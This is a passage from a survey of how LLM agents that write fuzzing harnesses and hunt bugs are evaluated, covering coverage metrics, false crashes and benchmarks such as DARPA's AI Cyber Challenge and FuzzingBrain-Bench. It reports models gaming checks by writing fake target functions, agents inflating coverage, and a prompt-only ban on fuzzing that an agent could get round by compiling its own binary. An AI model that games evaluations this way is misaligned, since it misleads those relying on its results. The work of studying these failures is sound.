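Lyu and colleagues measured coverage across the whole library, whichever harness was running. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing*, measured it in two ways and got very different answers. Their five agents wrote harnesses for seven methods in six Java libraries, at an average cost of $3.20 each. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, then ran these harnesses and the existing OSS-Fuzz ones from an empty corpus. (The paper's text gives the length of the runs as 12 hours, and a figure caption gives 8.)

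The agents use coverage to improve a harness, which gives them an incentive to inflate it by calling utility methods unrelated to the method under test. To prevent this, Loose and colleagues record coverage only while the target method runs. Their sample harness turns recording off while it prepares the parser's options, on for the call to the parser, and off again when the parser returns or throws an expected exception. A tool automatically adds these switches around the target calls, so the agent doesn't have to. But the switches run inside the harness, and their position determines which code counts toward coverage.

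Suppose two harnesses for the invented record parser both call `rec_open` and then `rec_next` on the same file from the fuzzer. One turns on coverage recording before `rec_open`, and the other turns it on between the two calls. The library executes the same code both times, but the first harness gets credit for every branch that runs in `rec_open` and the second gets none. A competitor whose harness turns recording on therefore controls part of the scoring.

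The agents' harnesses beat OSS-Fuzz's by a median of 26% on the targeted measure. When Loose and colleagues counted coverage across the whole package instead, the median lead shrank to 6%. On the JSON library jackson-databind, the OSS-Fuzz harness scored higher on the package-wide measure because it runs more code after the target method returns. The targeted measure excludes that code by design. Both measures are reasonable, but the 26% reflects how thoroughly a harness tests one method, so it would be wrong to quote it as a general gain in coverage.

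The targeted measure did uncover a real defect in the OSS-Fuzz harness for ANTLR4, a parser generator. The harness builds a grammar from the fuzzer's input and then tries to create a parser from it. Building the grammar always threw an exception, so coverage of the second step stayed at 0%. The agents' harness for that step reached it, although a timeout ended the ANTLR4 runs after 30 minutes.

FuzzBench guards its measurements by replaying saved inputs on its own build. This becomes difficult when each system writes its own harness, because harnesses may interpret the same bytes differently. If one harness reads a file as a chunk size followed by a record, a harness that reads the record from the first byte will misread that file. The evaluator therefore has to run each system's inputs through that system's harness, but can still control the measurement by instrumenting the library and denying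 the harness access to the recorder.

### Keeping the target and changing the inputs

The generators in the study by Vikram and Rohan Padhye do part of a harness's job by turning the fuzzer's bytes into a structured input, such as a JavaScript program. The code that passes this input to the library stayed the same, so the same library code was reachable with every generator. Their system, Gentoo, beat the human-written generators by a significant margin on four of the seven libraries, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the human-written generator. For the compression library Commons Compress, that generator produced purely random bytes, and the best agent version, which wrote valid BZip2 headers and tables, covered 148% more branches.

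On BCEL, a library for Java class files, the agents' generators covered 54% less than the human-written one, even though they ran more than six times as many inputs per second. The human-written generator built class files with BCEL's own functions. The agents' generators wrote the files byte by byte, and the parser rejected many of them early. A "human-written" baseline can evidently be anything from random bytes to expert work, so the label alone is little guide to how hard the baseline is to beat.

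The chess experiment by Yin and colleagues also left the target's input format unchanged, but compared an agent-built search with ordinary fuzzers. AFL++ covered slightly more edges than their system, ASA-Fuzz (about 470 to 450), but the median input in ASA-Fuzz's corpus made about 25 effective moves on the board, while AFL++'s made about three. Edge coverage doesn't capture this difference in depth, because the twentieth legal knight move executes much the same code as the first. Yin and colleagues suggest that AFL++ gained its extra edges in the code that rejects illegal moves.

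The measure of depth is itself biased toward ASA-Fuzz. ASA-Fuzz saves an input whenever it produces a new board position, while AFL++ saves one when it reaches new code. Yin and colleagues appear to have counted positions only in the saved corpora, which held 34,697 files for ASA-Fuzz and 732 for AFL++. AFL++ may have reached many positions that weren't counted because it discarded the inputs. This bias is unlikely to explain a 929-fold gap.

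### The two-by-two design

These experiments change either the harness or the search. When an agent brings both, a comparison with a fuzzer on the reference harness gives one number for two changes. Separating them takes four runs, one for each combination of search and harness. The counts below are invented:

| Distinct bugs found | Reference harness | Agent-written harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fuzzer search | 20 | 35 |
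| Agent search | 30 | 50 |

In the headline comparison, the agent with its own harness finds 50 bugs and the fuzzer with the reference harness finds 20, a gap of 30. The harness contributes 15 of these, which is the gain when the fuzzer uses the agent's harness. The search contributes 10, which is the gain when the agent's search runs on the reference harness. The remaining 5 (50 − 35 − 30 + 20) are the interaction between the two, and they appear only when the agent searches through its own harness. For example, an agent that wrote a harness for `rec_feed` can write inputs that exploit details of that harness, such as which byte sets the chunk size.

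Whichever change is made second gets credit for the interaction. If the harness changes first, the bug count goes from 20 to 35 to 50, which credits 15 bugs to the harness and 15 to the search. If the search changes first, the count goes from 20 to 30 to 50, which credits 20 to the harness and 10 to the search. Averaging the two orders gives 17.5 to the harness and 12.5 to the search. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, splits the interaction in half when there are two factors. That is a fair convention, but it doesn't explain why the interaction exists.

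Interactions are also hard to measure. If each of the four counts had an independent standard error of 2 bugs, the harness effect of 15 would have a standard error of 2.8 and the interaction of 5 a standard error of 4, so the harness effect would be clear but the interaction could easily be noise. The variation Lyu and colleagues found between sets of generated harnesses adds to this uncertainty, so the right-hand column needs several independently written harnesses. The 50 bugs also might not include all of the original 20, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

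Vikram and Padhye's study covers all four combinations of two search methods and two kinds of generator, although the searches are coverage-guided and random fuzzing, and neither is an agent. Coverage guidance raised coverage by an average of 40% with the human-written generators but hardly helped with the agent-written ones. This large interaction means that guidance helps a lot when the generator is crude and very little when it already produces valid files.

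*SyzHarness* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where handing the search back to a fuzzer helps. The task is to reproduce a known Linux kernel bug from the patch that fixed it. An agent writes a harness that does the necessary setup and leaves the uncertain values to Syzkaller, the standard kernel fuzzer. For example, one patch rejects disk commands shorter than six bytes. The language model alone worked out the right sequence of calls but set the length to 5, which the unpatched kernel handled safely. Only a length of 0 caused the crash, and the fuzzer found it by trying values. The combination reproduced 78% of 100 kernel bugs.

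No study here fills all four cells with a fuzzer and an agent:

| Study | Fuzzer, reference harness | Fuzzer, agent-written harness | Agent, reference harness | Agent, own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lyu and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Loose and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Vikram and Padhye | yes (human generator) | yes (agent's generator) | no | no |
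| Yin and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| Li and colleagues | yes (a directed kernel fuzzer) | yes | no | roughly (model alone, no fuzzer) |

FuzzAgent's 24-hour run is a borderline case because agents decide which harness AFL++ runs next. But AFL++ does the searching, and running AFL++ alone on the finished harnesses for a day covered slightly more code. FuzzAgent's result is therefore evidence that agents can write good harnesses, not that they search better than a fuzzer.

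When a study reports only that the fuzzer found 20 bugs on the original harness and the agent found 50 on its own, the most informative run to add is the fuzzer on the agent's harness. If the fuzzer also finds 50 bugs there, the harness explains the whole difference and the agent's search added nothing to the count. If the fuzzer still finds 20, which the reported counts also allow, the harness made no difference by itself.

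This control is usually cheap, because it takes some machine time but no further calls to a language model. The fourth run, with the agent confined to the reference harness, costs more and is harder to interpret, because the agent loses one of its normal tools. The fuzzer run also shows a maintainer how many bugs they could find by paying an agent once to write harnesses and then leaving an ordinary fuzzer running on them. In the invented table, that approach would find 35 of the 50 bugs.

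### What a new harness does to a percentage

Percentages add a further difficulty, because a new harness can change the total as well as the number found. Suppose that the library in the invented table has 80 known bugs, of which 40 are reachable through the reference harness and 70 through the agent's:

| | Bugs found | Share of reachable bugs | Share of all 80 bugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fuzzer, reference harness | 20 | 50% | 25% |
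| Fuzzer, agent-written harness | 35 | 50% | 44% |
| Agent, reference harness | 30 | 75% | 38% |
| Agent, own harness | 50 | 71% | 63% |

The fuzzer finds half of the reachable bugs with either harness, so all 15 of its extra bugs come from the wider reach. The agent's share of reachable bugs falls from 75% to 71% when it uses its own harness, even though it finds 20 more bugs. Someone comparing only those percentages would conclude that the new harness had made the results worse. The share of all 80 bugs avoids this mistake, but it combines reach and search in one figure. The evaluator may have to use that figure anyway, because it is hard to prove that a harness cannot reach a particular bug, as with Magma's unreached bugs.

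A coverage percentage also depends on the harness if it counts only the branches the harness can reach. A harness that calls the record parser's `copy_name` directly might cover 18 of 20 reachable branches, or 90%, and leave almost the whole library untested. A harness that parses complete files could cover 600 of 1,000 reachable branches, which is only 60%. Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by all the branches in each library, reachable or not. Their 20 libraries have 660,754 branches, of which FuzzAgent covered 27.2% and the OSS-Fuzz harnesses 18.7%. The 45.1% improvement is a gain of about 8.5 percentage points.

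Even a fixed total depends on which libraries it includes. OpenSSL and the image library OpenCV together hold more than half of those branches, and some of the other systems could not handle one or both. Counting only the 15 libraries that every system completed raises FuzzAgent's coverage after the same 24 hours from 27% to 53% and its lead over OSS-Fuzz from 45% to 64%, although the harnesses and inputs are the same.

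## When is a crash from an agent-written harness a real bug?

Agent-written harnesses often cause crashes that don't come from a fault in the library, but the bug counts in these tables treat every crash as a library fault. A sanitizer detects an invalid memory access, but it doesn't show whether the fault is in the library or the harness gave the library something that no working program would.

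### How a harness causes a false crash

Many functions have preconditions, which are conditions their callers must meet. A harness that passes 300 bytes to the record parser's `copy_name` breaks one, because that function leaves the length check to its callers. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in FlexBuffers, a data format from Google. The function `GetRoot` reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking its length, so it read outside the buffer when a generated harness passed it only one byte. But `flatc`, the project's command-line tool, calls a verification function before `GetRoot` that rejects any buffer shorter than three bytes, so the missing check cannot crash `flatc`.

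A harness can also pass arguments that no caller would produce. In LibRaw, a library for raw camera images, the function `crxDecodePlane` expects a pointer to a structure that describes an image and its tiles. A generated harness passed a buffer of up to 2,048 random bytes instead, so the function treated random bytes as memory addresses. The harness also didn't call the setup function that has to run before `crxDecodePlane`.

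Other false crashes come from mistakes about ownership, meaning which code must free a piece of memory and when. These can happen even if the harness calls only public functions. Suppose the record library keeps each entry's name in the reader's memory, and a harness contains these lines:

```c
    rec_entry entry;
    int status = rec_next(r, &entry);
    rec_close(r);                                /* also frees the entry's name */
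    if (status == REC_OK) rec_print(&entry);     /* reads freed memory */
```

AddressSanitizer reports a use of freed memory inside `rec_print`, a library function. If the manual says that entries are valid only until `rec_close`, the mistake is in the harness, even though the report looks like a library bug.

Lyu and colleagues give a less obvious example from libaom. The harness sets up the required structures and calls the public function `aom_codec_encode` with arguments of the right types. It misuses the function without breaking any rule in the interface summary that the harness generator PromeFuzz prepares for its model. A model that judges the crash from the stack trace and that summary is unlikely to detect the misuse.

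People also write harnesses that cause false crashes. Of the 53 faults that Sheng and colleagues found in OSS-Fuzz harnesses, 14 caused false crashes. They also asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working with AI-generated harnesses; 58% never replied and 10% refused. Those who answered worried mainly about the number of false reports they had already received from automated tools.

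### How often generated harnesses go wrong

Internal functions are especially hard to write harnesses for because they rarely have documentation. *HarnessAgent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first tested four language models on 85 functions from 29 C projects, with three attempts at each function. A harness passed if it compiled, called the target function, raised coverage, ran for 60 seconds without crashing and met an earlier study's tests for correct use.

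The 60-second rule rejects a harness that crashes in the first minute, on the assumption that the harness is probably at fault. This is sensible for code that fuzzers have tested for years. But in a function that nobody has fuzzed before, a real bug may well turn up that early, and the rule would reject the harness that found it.

The usual checks also passed some harnesses that tested a fake target. When a model couldn't work out how to call the target, it sometimes wrote its own function with the same name and called that instead. For the record parser, such a harness would contain a dummy `copy_name` and never run the library's version. When the models got only minimal information about the target, 10 of GPT-5 Mini's 56 passing harnesses contained a fake (the paper's introduction gives "over 10"), as did 24 of 61 for DeepSeek V3.2, 13 of 57 for Qwen3-Coder and 6 of 56 for Claude Haiku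 4.5. When the models were given header files and examples of code that calls the target, Claude produced no fakes, but DeepSeek still produced 23.

Yang and colleagues parsed each harness and rejected any that defined a function with the target's name. With this check, the number of genuine harnesses from GPT-5 Mini rose from 46 to 49, because the model had to keep trying. A fake harness, which calls a dummy function instead of the real target, mostly wastes computing time. It could also inflate a bug count, since a crash inside the dummy function is a bug in the model's own code.

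They then built HarnessAgent, which combines this check with tools for looking up source code, and tried it on 243 functions, one from each of 65 C and 178 C++ projects. Within three attempts, it produced a passing harness for 88% of the C functions and 81% of the C++ ones. When libFuzzer ran these harnesses for an hour each, 75.0% of them reached the target function and raised its coverage, while 12.5% never reached it. Between 5% and 10% of the harnesses crashed, whether HarnessAgent or an older tool wrote them. Yang and colleagues inspected the crashes by hand and traced them to flawed harnesses, not to bugs in the target functions.

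A later version of the paper adds a larger bug hunt in 11 libraries. A model chose promising functions, and HarnessAgent wrote working harnesses for 1,854 of them. Fuzzing these harnesses produced 15 real bugs and 43 false alarms. The share of real bugs varied widely between libraries, from four of five findings in liblouis, which translates text into braille, to none of nine in the network library libpcap. Yang and colleagues sort the false crashes into three classes: those where the harness put the library into an invalid state, mishandled the ownership of resources, or passed invalid arguments.

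### Filtering crashes with more agents

Amusuo and colleagues tried to reduce false crashes in OSS-Fuzz-Gen, which produces many of them because it targets functions deep inside a project. They ran tests on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, with ten trials per function. Without their changes, fuzzing produced 5,080 crashes, and the system's own crash analysis attributed about 70% of them to the harness.

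In their first method, before fuzzing starts, an agent reads the target function and its callers and writes constraints for the harness, such as which setup function to call first and how large a buffer must be. By a model's assessment, the share of harnesses that met every constraint rose from 38.9% to 63.1%, but crashes fell by only 4.8%, to 4,835. The paper reports a total reduction of 15%, which appears to be the sum of the reductions in the three batches (2.6%, 8.1% and 4.3%). A sample of 20 remaining crashes suggests why the effect was small. Twelve were in other functions that the harness called, for which the agent had written no constraints, and four were in code deeper in the call chain than the agent had analysed.

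The second method uses another agent after a crash to trace the crashing function's callers back to the project's outermost functions and decide whether the conditions for the crash could arise along the way. The agent dismissed 1,696 (61%) of the 2,785 crashes that the earlier analysis had classed as program errors. Together, the two agents add about eight cents to the cost of each harness.

The agent removed 61% of the reports, but this figure doesn't measure how many of those removals were correct. Amusuo and colleagues checked 20 of the agent's analyses by hand and considered only ten reliable. They also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it gave a consistent verdict on 68% of them.

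Of ten inconsistent cases examined, five resulted from different assumptions about how people use the software. One crash happens only when a user-controlled variable is zero, and the agent's answer depended on whether it assumed a user would ever set the variable to zero. Reading the code more carefully would not settle that. The `GetRoot` crash raises the same problem, because `GetRoot` is a public function and a program other than `flatc` can call it on a file without verifying the file first.

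### The rules for the zlib project

In its zlib project, Trail of Bits tried to settle in advance which crashes would count as real bugs by putting a strict definition of a reportable finding in the agent's goal. The firm warns that without such rules an agent will report invalid uses of the public interface, expected parser errors and misuse of internal functions. The agent set aside a null-callback crash that was real but required a caller to create a state that Trail of Bits considers extraordinarily unlikely in practice. It kept going until it had working proofs of concept with sanitizer output.

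The zlib post only outlines the rules, but Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) prints the complete goal for another project, a client library for the server-management system Kubernetes. Under this goal, an attacker controls only network responses and other remote data that the client accepts in normal use. The agent must reject any finding that depends on control of the local configuration, command-line arguments, credentials or installed plugins. It must also check known issues for duplicates and produce a minimal proof that works in a normal configuration. Trail of Bits recommends that every open-source project write a threat-model file that defines a valid bug without explaining how to find one.

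The firm also learned not to add other aims to the agent's goal. The zlib agent kept returning to the same part of the library, so the engineers added coverage requirements. The agent then pursued coverage at the expense of finding vulnerabilities. The engineers got much better results when they had the agent identify the five most promising parts of the library, then ran a separate session on each and one more that was free to look elsewhere.

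Even a strict definition needs to specify which code counts as part of the target. The zlib agent wrote harnesses for MiniZip and for sample programs such as `gzjoin`, which come with zlib's source code but are not part of the library. An evaluator could reasonably include or exclude crashes in this code, or in the variants of zlib that the agent compiled with non-default options.

For bugs in the Rust compiler, Trail of Bits had one model check that each candidate posed a genuine security risk and a different model examine the proof of concept. If a candidate passed both checks, a person then checked for duplicates. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that, across the whole programme, engineers manually reviewed every security issue before it reached a maintainer, because the models still produced many false positives. The zlib findings are therefore not evidence that an agent with good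 rules can work without a reviewer.

### Four tests of validity

An evaluator comparing an agent with a fuzzer needs to apply the same test to every crash. The main options are to replay the crashing input on the reference harness, find a call path from a public interface to the crashing code, reproduce the crash through the shipped program, or check whether the maintainer fixed the bug.

Replay takes the least work and needs no judgement, so it is attractive for benchmarks. But it wrongly rejects every real bug that the reference harness cannot reach, such as the crash in `rec_feed`. A faulty reference harness can also hide bugs in code it was meant to test. One OSS-Fuzz harness for OpenSSL called functions in the wrong order. After Sheng and colleagues corrected the order, the harness exposed an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's DES code for more than 25 years.

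Replay also wrongly accepts crashes that the reference harness causes. Suppose the record library's manual requires callers to load a character table before reading one rare type of record, and the reference harness never does so. A file with such a record would crash the harness but not a correctly written program. If the record also needs a valid checksum, an agent is much more likely than a fuzzer to produce such a file and receive credit for a bug. Maintainers' harnesses may also call internal functions on purpose. Sheng and colleagues accept these calls because maintainers know their own code, but a successful replay therefore doesn't prove that a public function can trigger the crash.

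In the strict form of the public call path test, as Sheng and colleagues define it, some harness that uses only public functions, and uses them correctly, must be able to reproduce the crash at the same place in the library. In general, no program can decide this from the source code, so their system mainly checks a weaker condition, that a chain of calls leads from some public function to the target code. This weaker check wrongly accepts the 300-byte crash in `copy_name`, because `rec_next` calls `copy_name`, though never with a name that long. It also wrongly accepts the harness that prints an entry after closing the reader. It can reject a real bug if the program chooses at run time which function to call, because the tools that map calls often miss such links.

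The strict form avoids most of these errors, but someone has to decide what counts as correct use. Ormandy (2022), in *zlib memory corruption on deflate (i.e. compress)*, reported that zlib could corrupt memory while compressing certain inputs. The example that triggered the bug used `Z_FIXED`, a public option that is not the default.

A message in Openwall's mailing-list archive (2022) calculates what it would take to trigger the zlib bug with default settings as well as with `Z_FIXED`. By default, a block holds at most 16,384 items, and the bug requires them to take up more than 49,152 bytes, or more than 24 bits each on average. With `Z_FIXED`, an item can take up to 31 bits. With the default strategy, zlib uses the smaller of two encodings, so both would have to exceed the limit. An evaluator who accepts any public option can count this bug immediately, but one who insists on default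 settings must first determine whether they can trigger it.

A crash that can be reproduced through the shipped program is hard to dispute, because the agent's harness is no longer involved. But requiring this wrongly rejects bugs in functions that the program does not use. Suppose the record library comes with a tool called `recdump` that reads complete files. No file will make `recdump` call `rec_feed`, but a network server built on the library could still crash there. Release builds also lack sanitizers, so the evaluator may have to recompile the program with one. If only vulnerabilities should count, this test wrongly accepts crashes that an attacker cannot cause, such as one that requires control of the user's configuration file.

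A maintainer's fix adds the judgement of someone who knows the software, but it can take a long time. In August 2026, Trail of Bits listed 2,055 reported issues for the whole programme, with 472 accepted patches and 1,376 issues waiting for someone to write a patch. Counting only accepted patches would leave out 77% of the reported issues, mostly because nobody had fixed them yet.

This test also depends on what counts as "fixed". The zlib bug that Ormandy reported in March 2022 had been fixed publicly in 2018, but no release had included the fix. A maintainer might also add a length check to `copy_name` as a precaution, because adding one line is less work than proving that no caller needs it. The test would then wrongly accept a false crash as a real bug.

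False-positive rates are hard to interpret when some bug reports are unanswered. Sheng and colleagues submitted 42 reports, of which maintainers fixed 20, confirmed nine and rejected two, while 11 were still awaiting review. Their false-positive rate of 4.8% counts those 11 as real bugs. The rate would be 6.5% (two of 31) without them, or 31% if maintainers rejected them all. These rates also cover only submitted reports. In the main run, the system had already attributed 44 of 81 crashes to its own harnesses and set them aside. The 4.8% is therefore not comparable with the 94% that Sheng and colleagues list for NEXZZER, another harness generator, which is a share of all 7,291 crashes.

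### One set of crashes, four counts

Suppose an agent reports 20 distinct crashes in the record library, nine of which are real bugs. The table shows how many an evaluator would count under each test, using the weak form of the call-path test and a 90-day deadline for fixes. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of crash | Reported | Replay on reference harness | Public call path | Shipped program | Maintainer's fix |
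|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real bugs reachable through `rec_open` | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Real bugs reachable only through `rec_feed` | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| False: internal functions called with impossible arguments | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| False: public functions misused | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| False: reference harness at fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **5** | **18** | **4** | **7** |

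The agent's bug count ranges from four to 18, depending on how crashes are judged. The maintainers' total of seven includes two false crashes and leaves out four real bugs. It is the closest to the true total of nine only because these errors partly cancel. Checking crashes against the shipped program lets in no false crashes but misses more than half of the real bugs.

The choice of test can also decide which system wins. Suppose a fuzzer running the reference harness finds six real bugs, all of which crash `recdump` and get fixed in time, so it scores six under every test. The agent loses with five under replay and four on the shipped program, but wins with 18 under the call-path test and seven on maintainers' fixes. On the true count, the agent wins by nine to six.

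An evaluator could get closer to the true number of bugs by requiring a reproduction that uses only public functions, then asking someone who knows the library to check the calls against the manual. In this example, a careful reviewer would accept all 9 real bugs and reject the 11 false crashes, but would have to examine up to 20 reproductions by hand.

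## What do benchmarks let an agent change?

Benchmarks for agents mostly avoid this kind of manual review by supplying a harness and counting only the inputs that crash it. Some also let the agent fuzz the harness and build modified copies of the target, while others let it do little more than read code and submit files.

### The AI Cyber Challenge final

In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven cyber reasoning systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source C and Java projects without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues, counts 48 scored challenges built from 24 projects. The challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities, and the organisers had written most of these themselves so that language models could not have seen them in training. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.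 The projects came with 301 harnesses in total, ranging from one for the video decoder dav1d to 55 for the network-traffic library nDPI.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that enables a "harness-reachable crash". To score, a system had to submit the crashing bytes and name the supplied harness and sanitizer needed to reproduce the crash. The organisers then replayed the bytes with libFuzzer. The crash also had to reveal a problem in the project's own code, not just in the harness. The same definition applied to vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. If the invented record parser had been a challenge with only its reference harness, the crash in `rec_feed` would not have counted as a vulnerability.

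This definition makes failures easier to interpret than in Magma, where some bugs that no fuzzer reached may be unreachable through the harness. The organisers of the final made PoVs for the vulnerabilities they planted, so a system that missed one could have found it.

The rules put almost no limits on how the systems searched. Each system received the harnesses' source and a standard way to build them, so it could fuzz copies of the programs the organisers would use for judging. All seven did this, running several fuzzers in parallel. Shellphish's system also had a language model insert annotations that reported the program's state to the fuzzer. Team Atlanta and Shellphish both altered the sanitizers for Java, and five teams brought seeds they had collected before the competition. The guide doesn't forbid private harnesses, but an input found through one could score only if it also crashed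 a supplied harness.

DARPA penalised inaccurate submissions by multiplying a system's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of its submissions on that challenge that were accurate. A system that was wrong half the time lost 6% of its points, and one that was wrong nine times out of ten lost 66%. A crash that the organisers could not reproduce counted as inaccurate, while a duplicate crash or one caused by the harness counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate. DARPA did this partly to stop systems from submitting guesses until the scoring service accepted one.

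Five further challenges had no harnesses, and the organisers did not score them. Zhang, Park and colleagues list them as the FreeRTOS kernel, lwIP, OpenSSL, jt808 and sms4j. OpenSSL also appeared among the scored challenges, with 30 harnesses. DARPA treated work on challenges without harnesses as "unscored research", and a system could upload artifacts related to its discoveries through a separate endpoint. It could do the same on an ordinary challenge to extend the harnesses or explore code that none of them covered. Participation was optional and came with no extra budget. DARPA offered only possible recognition "for certain achievements" and planned to include the teams' work in a public archive of the competition.

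A team's submissions there could not change its rank, so the final standings are not evidence of how well these systems write harnesses. To score harness writing, the organisers would have had to decide which crashes from seven sets of agent-written harnesses were real.

### FuzzingBrain-Bench

A newer benchmark also supplies the harness and credits any crash through it, but allows the agent to do much less during the search. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) assembled 77 challenges from published bug reports, some of which came from QuartetFuzz, an earlier project with the same lead author. The challenges cover 43 open-source projects, with 36 in C, 32 in C++ and nine in Java. Each contains a version of a project with at least one confirmed bug. The researchers kept a challenge only if the known crashing input caused the same crash in all three runs through the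 harness. They then removed that input, the bug report and the project's version history.

The agent has three tools. The first, `setup`, returns the task and the harness's configuration. The second, `exec`, runs shell commands in the source directory, without network access. The third, `run_poc_on_harness`, runs the graded binary three times on a file the agent provides. This binary is the harness and library compiled with a sanitizer, and the agent can run it only through this tool because it cannot open the directory that holds it. The tool returns the program's raw output and, if there was a crash, whether the agent had already produced the same one.

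The benchmark counts memory errors, failed assertions, memory leaks, oversized memory requests and timeouts as valid crashes, even if the fault is in another library that the target uses. It rejects a crash if its location is in the harness or if the run printed nothing. The location check misses harness faults that cause a crash inside the library, such as when the harness prints a record entry after closing the reader.

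To recognise repeated crashes, the benchmark gives each one a signature made up of the type of fault and up to three function names from the call stack, excluding functions that belong to the sanitizer, the system or the harness. A crash counts only if all three runs produce the same signature. This requirement can give inconsistent results. One model submitted the same 150,032-byte file for ImageMagick twice. The file made four functions call each other in a cycle until the stack ran out, and the signature depended on which of the four was running at that point. The three signatures happened to match on the first submission, so the crash counted as new, but they differed on the second, and the benchmark rejected it.

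One bug can also have several signatures, as Sheng and colleagues acknowledge, if the program reaches it by different routes. On one challenge from the FlatBuffers library, a single model produced 11 signatures. The benchmark therefore counts at most three per challenge, multiplies the number counted by a difficulty weight from one to five, and adds up the results.

The researchers tested three Anthropic models, all since superseded, with a limit of 100 turns and 30 minutes per challenge:

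| Model | Challenges crashed, of 77 | Score, of 579 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 156 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 58 |

The maximum of 579 is misleading for these three models. The difficulty weights come from the models' own results, which the researchers admit is circular. The 13 challenges that no model crashed received the highest weight and are worth 195 points together, so none of the three could have scored more than 384. Opus scored 34% of the 579 points, or 51% of the 384.

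### The ban on fuzzing the graded harness

Sheng and colleagues hide the graded binary to stop a model from fuzzing it directly. They argue that the score would otherwise depend on how long the model could fuzz, when it should depend on how well the model understood the target.

This concern is reasonable when the goal is to rank language models. Fuzzing projects found many of the known bugs, and an ordinary fuzzer on the same harness could probably find some of them again. A model that only ran a fuzzer would then get the same credit as one that had worked out the file format.

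But a ban on fuzzing is a blunt way to deal with this. Every run already has the same 30-minute limit, so if every model also had the same processor, their scores would differ according to how they used the same fuzzing time. Using it well takes understanding, since a model has to write good seeds or a generator that produces correct checksums. The ban also disadvantages a model that has understood almost everything. In the SyzHarness study, a fuzzer had to supply the one value that the model had got wrong. On FuzzingBrain-Bench, an agent has to try such values one file at a time.

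Even with the ban, the score depends on effort. Opus stopped after a median of 51 turns, although the prompt told it to keep searching. The researchers say this is why it scored below Sonnet on the easier challenges.

The hidden directory keeps the agent from fuzzing the graded binary, but the ban on building its own harness binary is only an instruction in the prompt. The agent has a shell and the source code of both the library and the harness, so it could compile a copy and fuzz that if the environment includes a compiler. The published list of the environment's contents does not mention one.

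The ban is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to compare agents with fuzzers, because a fuzzer cannot compete if it is limited to 100 turns at one file per turn. Even LLVM's toy program took far more inputs than that to crash. An evaluator could instead give a fuzzer the binary for 30 minutes and compare the two scores. At 1,000 runs a second, the fuzzer would make 1.8 million attempts against the agent's hundred or so. That would fairly compare reading code with mutating inputs on one harness, but it would underrate an agent that would normally start the fuzzer itself, as the agent in the zlib project did.

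### Which crash counts

The AI Cyber Challenge and FuzzingBrain-Bench accept any real crash through the harness. Other benchmarks require a particular bug. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 projects and the developers later fixed. In the main task, the agent gets a short description of the bug and the source code from before the fix. It submits files to a container through a script, sees the program's output and tries again. The evaluators run its final file on builds from before and after the fix. If the file crashes only the earlier build, the agent has reproduced the bug.

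This check needs no human judgement. It also filters out most crashes caused by the harness, since these would normally occur on both builds. But it depends on the developers' fix, which may be incomplete. Sheng and colleagues left the fixed build out of their benchmark for that reason.

The 2025 version of CyberGym also credits any crash on the fixed build, as a separate category. An agent can earn this credit by finding a new vulnerability, but a crash caused by a fault in the harness could also earn it. Wang and colleagues examined 540 inputs that crashed fixed builds. Only 32 of them still crashed the latest versions of the projects, and manual analysis found nine distinct vulnerabilities among those.

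CyberGym prefers reproduction to open-ended discovery partly because it considers the long, repeated runs that fuzzing research recommends too expensive for agents. This choice limits what it can show about agents and fuzzers, because OSS-Fuzz found every bug in the set. Fuzzers, given enough time, have in effect already scored 100%. An agent can find the bugs faster or more cheaply, but it cannot find more of them than fuzzers did on the main task.

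SEC-bench, another benchmark of known vulnerabilities, is stricter about the crash. Sheng and colleagues report that an input must cause the same sanitizer error at the expected location. CSAW's 2026 student contest, the *Cyber Reasoning Challenge*, combines the two approaches. A PoV must crash the vulnerable build with the intended crash signature and leave the organisers' corrected build running normally.

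Suppose a benchmark uses the record parser with its reference harness, and its known bug is the overlong name in a sealed record. The fix adds a length check. An agent could submit five kinds of crash:

| Crash | AI Cyber Challenge | FuzzingBrain-Bench | CyberGym (2025) | SEC-bench | Student contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlong name, at the expected place | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
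| Overlong name, at a different place | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Another real bug: 65,536 records | yes | yes | as a crash on the fixed build | no | no |
| Library crash caused by the reference harness | no, if reviewers notice | yes | as a crash on the fixed build | no | no |
| Bug reachable only through `rec_feed` | no | no | no | no | no |

The crash in the second row could happen if the name's buffer and a pointer belong to the same structure. A slightly overlong name would then overwrite the pointer without a sanitizer report, and the program would crash later, when `rec_close` uses the pointer. The bug is the same, but SEC-bench and the student contest would reject this crash. If an agent submitted the crashes in the first two rows, FuzzingBrain-Bench would probably count two findings, because the function names differ. DARPA also tested whether the organisers' patch stopped both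 crashes, so it would probably have counted one.

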